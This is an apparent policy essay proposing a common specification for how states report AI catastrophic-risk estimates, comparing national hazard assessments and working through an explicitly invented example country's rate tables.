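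Only a few countries gave time horizons, and only some put numbers on the impacts. Belgium, which described its method in unusual detail, noted that the probability of man-made risks is hard to quantify because people are unpredictable. It described the probability of emerging risks only in words. AI risk is emerging and largely man-made, so officials who follow their usual practice may well describe its probability in words too.

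### Nine countries and five shared hazards

Differences between national methods are easier to see when every country assesses the same hazard. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, compares how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The countries face similar risks from these hazards, but their estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably.

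A forum post co-written by the researcher Nick Wilson repeats some of the figures. Switzerland put the probability of a volcanic eruption affecting it at 1 in 70,000. The UK put its own between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4, which is at least 3,500 times higher and matches the 5–25% band in its risk register. If that band covered five years and the Swiss figure covered one year, the UK's annual rate would still be between 700 and 4,000 times higher.

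Some of the gap may be real, since the UK is closer to Iceland's volcanoes. But the two governments probably assumed eruptions of very different sizes. The CSS report's baseline for a very large eruption in Europe, about 1 in 3,000 a year, lies between the two national figures. If both governments had estimated the probability of that event, readers could have seen how much they actually disagreed.

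A fixed definition lets readers compare estimates over time, as Switzerland's estimates for solar storms show. In 2015 Swiss analysts put the chance of a storm of a specified strength at 1 in 80 a year, and in 2020 they put it at 1 in 1,700. The strength and the unit had not changed, so readers could tell that the analysts had changed their minds, which they did because of a new mathematical analysis. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common after all, so the 2020 estimate could be wrong even though its meaning is clear.

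### Safety limits in a shared format

Safety regulators have had more success with a common format. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, reviewed limits on accidents that kill many people and was meant to help the agency decide on shipments of natural gas. It covered several countries and industries and left out qualitative measures, which cannot be compared with a standard value.

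One of the limits comes from the American standard for liquefied gas plants. Accidents that kill at least N people are unacceptable if their annual frequency is above 1 in 1,000 divided by N, and acceptable if it is below 1 in 100,000 divided by N. For 100 deaths, the thresholds are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Between the two thresholds, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

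Ehrhart and colleagues could place this limit in the middle of the range because other limits also give an annual frequency for a number of deaths. The shared format did not bring regulators closer to agreement, but it lets anyone see how much their limits differ.

The format can still mislead if the units differ. A Dutch method divides the risk of transporting dangerous goods by the length of the route, and Ehrhart and colleagues advise against this. Suppose a 100 km railway line and a 1,000 km line each have one expected death every 1,000 years. The longer line looks ten times safer per kilometre, so it could pass a limit that the shorter line fails. An average risk per AI model can mislead in the same way.

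Some national rules cannot be put on this kind of graph. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, Germany did not assess the frequency of accidents at hazardous plants. It chose reference accidents, left out larger ones such as the collapse of a tank, and required a minimum distance from the plant. Comparing German and Dutch limits therefore cannot show whether German plants are as safe as Dutch ones.

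### A one-page specification for AI

The EU's experience suggests that an AI specification should set the scales and definitions as well as the headings. These eight rules would be the same for every state.

1. **Severity.** States give separate rates for events that kill more than 50, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million people worldwide within two years of the event's start. Harms that have the same planners or the same underlying fault, and that occur within 12 months, are one event.
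2. **Injuries and losses.** These have their own lines. A serious injury means at least a week in hospital or a permanent disability. Losses mean property damage plus net lost output, in 2026 US dollars, and exclude falls in share prices.
3. **Routes.** States cover misuse of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear materials; cyberattacks; loss of control; accidental failures; and anything else. Military and government uses count. Each event goes under the route that started it.
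4. **Attribution.** An event counts if it would not have happened without frontier AI models, taken together. States do not subtract disasters that AI prevents.
5. **Territory.** An impact-based figure covers events that kill or seriously injure someone in the state or cost it at least $10 million. A source-based figure covers events anywhere that involved the state's models. If two states' models were involved, each state counts half an event.
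6. **Unit.** The unit is the expected number of events per year, counted in the year the harm begins, for each of the next five years. Source-based figures also come with a figure per model family.
7. **Fleet.** States describe the models they assume will be in use, what those models can do, and which safeguards they have.
8. **Range.** States give the mean and the range that the estimators think is 90% likely to contain the true rate.

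Rule 8 requires the mean because means can be added together, which is usually not true of medians. Counting half an event under rule 5 lets the source-based figures of all states add up to a world total.

State G is an invented country of 20 million people, whose AI companies have three model families in use. This table gives its annual rates for 2027.

| Severity | Impact-based rate | 90% range | Source-based rate | 90% range |
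|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | 0.5% | 0.05–2% | 0.8% | 0.1–3% |
| More than 1,000 deaths | 0.2% | 0.01–0.8% | 0.1% | 0.01–0.5% |
| More than 100,000 deaths | 0.08% | 0.002–0.4% | 0.03% | 0.001–0.1% |
| More than 1 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.001–0.2% | 0.02% | 0.0005–0.1% |
| More than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined | 0.9% | 0.1–3% | 1% | 0.2–4% |
| Losses above $1 billion | 3% | 0.5–10% | 4% | 0.7–12% |
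| Losses above $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.02–1% | 0.2% | 0.01–0.7% |
| Over 50 dead or seriously injured, and losses above $1 billion | 0.7% | 0.08–3% | 0.8% | 0.1–3% |

The rest of the page describes the assumptions behind these rates.

| Field | State G's entry |
|---|---|
| Estimators | 12 officials and 12 outside experts, December 2026 |
| Later years, more than 50 deaths, impact-based | 0.6% in 2028, 0.7% in 2029, 0.8% in 2030, 0.9% in 2031 |
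| Routes, more than 50 deaths, impact-based | Biological and other weapons 0.2%, cyberattacks 0.1%, loss of control 0.1%, accidents 0.1% |
| Expected deaths in G | 20 a year |
| Fleet | 30 model families worldwide, of which 8 have open weights and 4 are used only inside companies; 60 families by 2031 |
| Capabilities and safeguards | Two families could guide a novice through making a known virus if their safeguards failed; safeguards stay as they were in December 2026 |
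| G's own model families, more than 50 deaths | 0.6% for the highest, 0.3% on average |
| Irreversible harm | 0.4% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control by the end of 2050 |

For events with more than 50 deaths, G's source-based rate is higher than its impact-based rate, because its companies sell their models worldwide and most attacks using them would happen abroad. For events with more than a million deaths, the impact-based rate is higher, because a disaster that large would almost certainly reach G whoever made the model, and other countries make 27 of the 30 model families. If G compared the two rates at only one threshold, the result would depend on which threshold it picked.

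The figures for G's own models add up to its source-based rate of 0.8%. One model family accounts for three-quarters of that rate, so a regulator would know which models to examine first, even if G withheld the family's name from the public.

A full breakdown by death threshold, route, territory and year would require 200 figures (4 × 5 × 2 × 5), most of them guesses. G breaks down only the rate for more than 50 deaths. For the higher thresholds, naming the route that contributes most would be enough.

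### Testing the specification

The most important test is whether two teams in different states interpret the specification in the same way. An organiser describes 20 imaginary disasters and supplies all the facts. Each team works out how many events there were, which thresholds they passed, whether they count as AI events and which states should include them. Most cases should be borderline, like the hospital attacks in six countries or the attacker who consulted two models, because teams will agree on easy cases even if the rules are bad. The task involves no forecasting, so if the teams give different answers, the rules probably need rewriting.

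The teams then estimate an annual rate for the same reference scenario. It might describe a small group, including one trained biologist, that tries to release a known virus in a large city, with a specified fleet and set of safeguards. Suppose one team expects two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people, and the other expects one attempt every two years, each with a 0.4% chance. Their annual rates are 2% and 0.2%. The tenfold gap comes from a factor of 4 in the number of attempts and a factor of 2.5 in the chance that an attempt kills more than 50 people.

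The specification can pass this test even though the estimates are far apart. Each team should recalculate the rate using the other's inputs. If the results match the other team's, the two are measuring the same thing and disagree only about attackers. If they don't, one team may be counting deaths over a longer period or treating a series of attacks as one attempt.

A second test is whether an outsider can convert every figure without asking G for help. This table tries five conversions.

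| What the reader wants | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event with more than 50 deaths within five years | 1 − e^(−0.035), since the five annual rates add up to 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Score on the UK's likelihood scale | 3.4% over five years, or 1.1% over two | 3 in both cases |
| Annual rate of events that meet California's severity thresholds | 0.9% + 3% − 0.7% | At most 3.2% |
| Annual rate of events with more than 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses | 0.5% + 0.3%, minus an unknown overlap | 0.5–0.75% |
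| Expected deaths per million people | 20 ÷ 20 | 1 a year |

Two of the conversions do not give an exact answer, so the draft fails its own test. California counts only property damage, but G's losses include lost output, which makes 3.2% an upper limit. States could fix this by reporting property damage and lost output separately. G also does not publish how many events pass both 50 deaths and $100 billion. The overlap is at least 0.05% if every disaster with a million deaths costs more than $100 billion.

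Adding a line for every possible overlap would soon fill the page. A better solution is an annex that lists each scenario the estimators considered, with its rate, deaths, injuries and losses. Anyone could then apply a new definition by adding up the rates of the scenarios that meet it. But the annex would contain the details most useful to attackers. States could follow the EU's practice and exclude sensitive information from what they have to share, or show the full list only to governments they trust.

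The last test is whether any field depends on national custom. An official in another country receives the completed page with G's name removed and tries to explain each entry. If they need to consult G's laws or handbooks to explain an entry, that field fails. G's entry on safeguards would currently fail, because "as they were in December 2026" means little to someone who does not know what the safeguards were then.

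A country's assessment method can suit its own planning and still prevent comparison with other countries. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (2025) combines a hazard's impact with its "likelihood or plausibility", and uses plausibility for deliberate attacks. A plausibility score can help Swiss planners rank attacks, but it cannot be converted into an annual rate because it does not refer to any period. If Switzerland assessed AI misuse this way, its estimate could not be compared with G's.

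### One threshold or several

A single threshold would be much simpler. Legislators could write it into a law, journalists could report it accurately, and experts would probably answer one question more carefully than four. Experts asked for four rates might also make up a pattern, for example by dividing each answer by three to get the next.

But a single figure can make very different dangers look the same. Suppose State H also has a rate of 0.5% for events with more than 50 deaths, but none of its scenarios kills more than 1,000 people. If every event killed only the minimum for its size range, the events in H's estimate would cause an average of about one death every four years. On the same assumption, the events in G's estimate would kill about 530 people a year worldwide, 500 of them in disasters with more than a million deaths.

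Wilson's post illustrates a similar problem with six hypothetical national risks. He and his co-author varied the severity of the scenario, the time horizon, the discount rate on future harm and the decision rule, and the ranking of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses. They also plotted the risks on a standard grid of likelihood and impact. Three fell in the same high-priority area, even though one had 20 times the expected deaths of another. Because the risks are hypothetical, the results do not show how often real rankings would change. But a state that publishes actual rates at several thresholds keeps the detail that is lost when risks are sorted into broad bands.

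The top categories on most national scales have also been set too low. According to Wilson's post, Covid-19 was worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most national risk assessments. The CSS report found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories roughly matching Covid-19, and even those would not separate it from something much worse. The AI specification has the same weakness, because its highest category includes both a pandemic that kills 2 million people and one that kills 2 billion. States could add a line for events that kill a tenth of humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts about.

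The Netherlands has used more than one level for critical infrastructure since 2015. Theocharidou and Giannopoulos give the lower thresholds as 1,000 people killed, seriously injured or chronically ill, or €5 billion in damage. The higher thresholds are 10,000 people or €50 billion. Both pairs have the same ratio of €5 million in damage per casualty.

Four death thresholds seem worth the extra work. A government that wants a headline figure can still use one of them, provided every government uses the same one.

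### Numbers or capability thresholds

States could avoid most of this arithmetic by comparing what their models can do. For example, G might report that two model families have passed the capability threshold for helping a novice make a virus, while H reports none. Governments can test these claims themselves. The OECD's account of the Paris summit notes that participants valued thresholds that can be checked, and that outside organisations can assess capabilities as well as developers can.

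But if H does not screen orders of synthetic DNA, G's models may endanger people in H more than people in G, and a count of capable models would still make H look safer. Capability thresholds can also be too vague to compare. One company framework assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes them as abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". It scored 0% even on a test that would have accepted scenarios described in words if they included probabilities.

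A capability threshold also tends to tie a company to a particular safeguard, which may turn out to be unnecessary or too weak. Koessler and colleagues see this as one reason to set limits on risk, since a risk limit leaves a company free to change its methods. Even so, they would use risk estimates to inform decisions about models, not to determine them by a strict rule.

The specification can use both capability tests and national rates. G's page states which capabilities it assumes, so readers can tell when the estimate is out of date. If a third model family becomes able to guide novices through making a virus in March 2027, readers will know that G's figures for biological misuse describe an earlier situation. Capability tests will usually be the better guide for deciding whether to release one model. But a finance ministry deciding whether to spend more on AI risk or on floods can't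 rely on those tests and needs a national rate.

### Whether AI risk is too uncertain for units to matter

Critics could reasonably object that precision about units is wasted effort. The worried and sceptical groups questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160, even with a shared definition. Confusing a five-year probability with a one-year probability changes the rate by a factor of about five, which may seem unimportant by comparison.

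The objection has some merit when units differ slightly, but differences in definition can easily affect estimates more than disagreement about the risk does. Lowering the threshold from a million deaths to 50 can multiply a rate by 20,000. The Swiss and British figures for volcanoes differed by a factor of thousands, although geologists know far more about volcanoes than anyone knows about AI catastrophes.

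A comparison between two states can also be more reliable than either estimate. G's rate for more than 50 deaths could be anywhere from 0.05% to 2%, largely because nobody knows how capable next year's models will be. H will face the same models, so if G's estimate is ten times too high, H's probably is too. An expert might be fairly confident that H's weak controls on synthetic DNA give it twice G's biological risk, without knowing either rate to within a factor of ten. The comparison is more reliable only if the same experts assess both states or the two teams share their assumptions about the models. The figures must also cover the same period. If H's covers two years and G's covers five, H's probability will look slightly lower than G's, even though its risk is twice as high.

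Other fields have long had to quantify risks with little data. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which deals with expert forecasts of melting ice sheets and rising seas, notes that risk analysts have used expert judgement for over 50 years in areas such as nuclear safety, earthquakes and volcanoes, usually without enough data or validated models. The paper also argues that not knowing the true probabilities is no reason to avoid giving numbers, because the numbers are meant to describe what experts believe and how unsure they are.

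In structured versions of this method, analysts test the experts on questions with known answers. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer. Analysts can then give more weight to the experts who do well. G could use questions about next year's ransomware losses or the results of capability tests. Doing well on these would show that an expert knows their own limits, but it would be weaker evidence about their forecasts of disasters with a million deaths, because nobody can check those in the same way.

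False precision is a more serious worry. Once G publishes 0.5%, ministers will probably quote it without the range, and they could claim a fall to 0.4% the next year as a political success even if it came from replacing two panel members. G can reduce this risk by rounding to one significant figure, never printing a rate without its range, and asking part of the old panel to repeat its estimate whenever the membership changes. If the same people still give 0.5%, the fall came from the new members.

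Participants in Paris raised a different concern, that a number can hide the value judgements behind it. The OECD's account calls this "quantification bias". G's 0.5% depends on decisions to ignore a disaster that kills 40 people, to leave out the disasters that AI prevents and to count a death abroad the same as one at home. Describing the risk in words, as Denmark does, would involve the same decisions but make them harder to find. Printing the eight rules on the same page as the figures at least lets people object to the rules.

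The participants also warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk, since cybercrime is well established and loss of control is much newer. G's route figures have this problem because they give 0.1% for both cyberattacks and loss of control, although the first estimate can draw on years of incidents and the second mostly on reasoning and laboratory tests. Each route should therefore have its own range. If G's experts thought the rate for loss of control could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 0.5%, they should publish that range, even if it makes the page look less authoritative.
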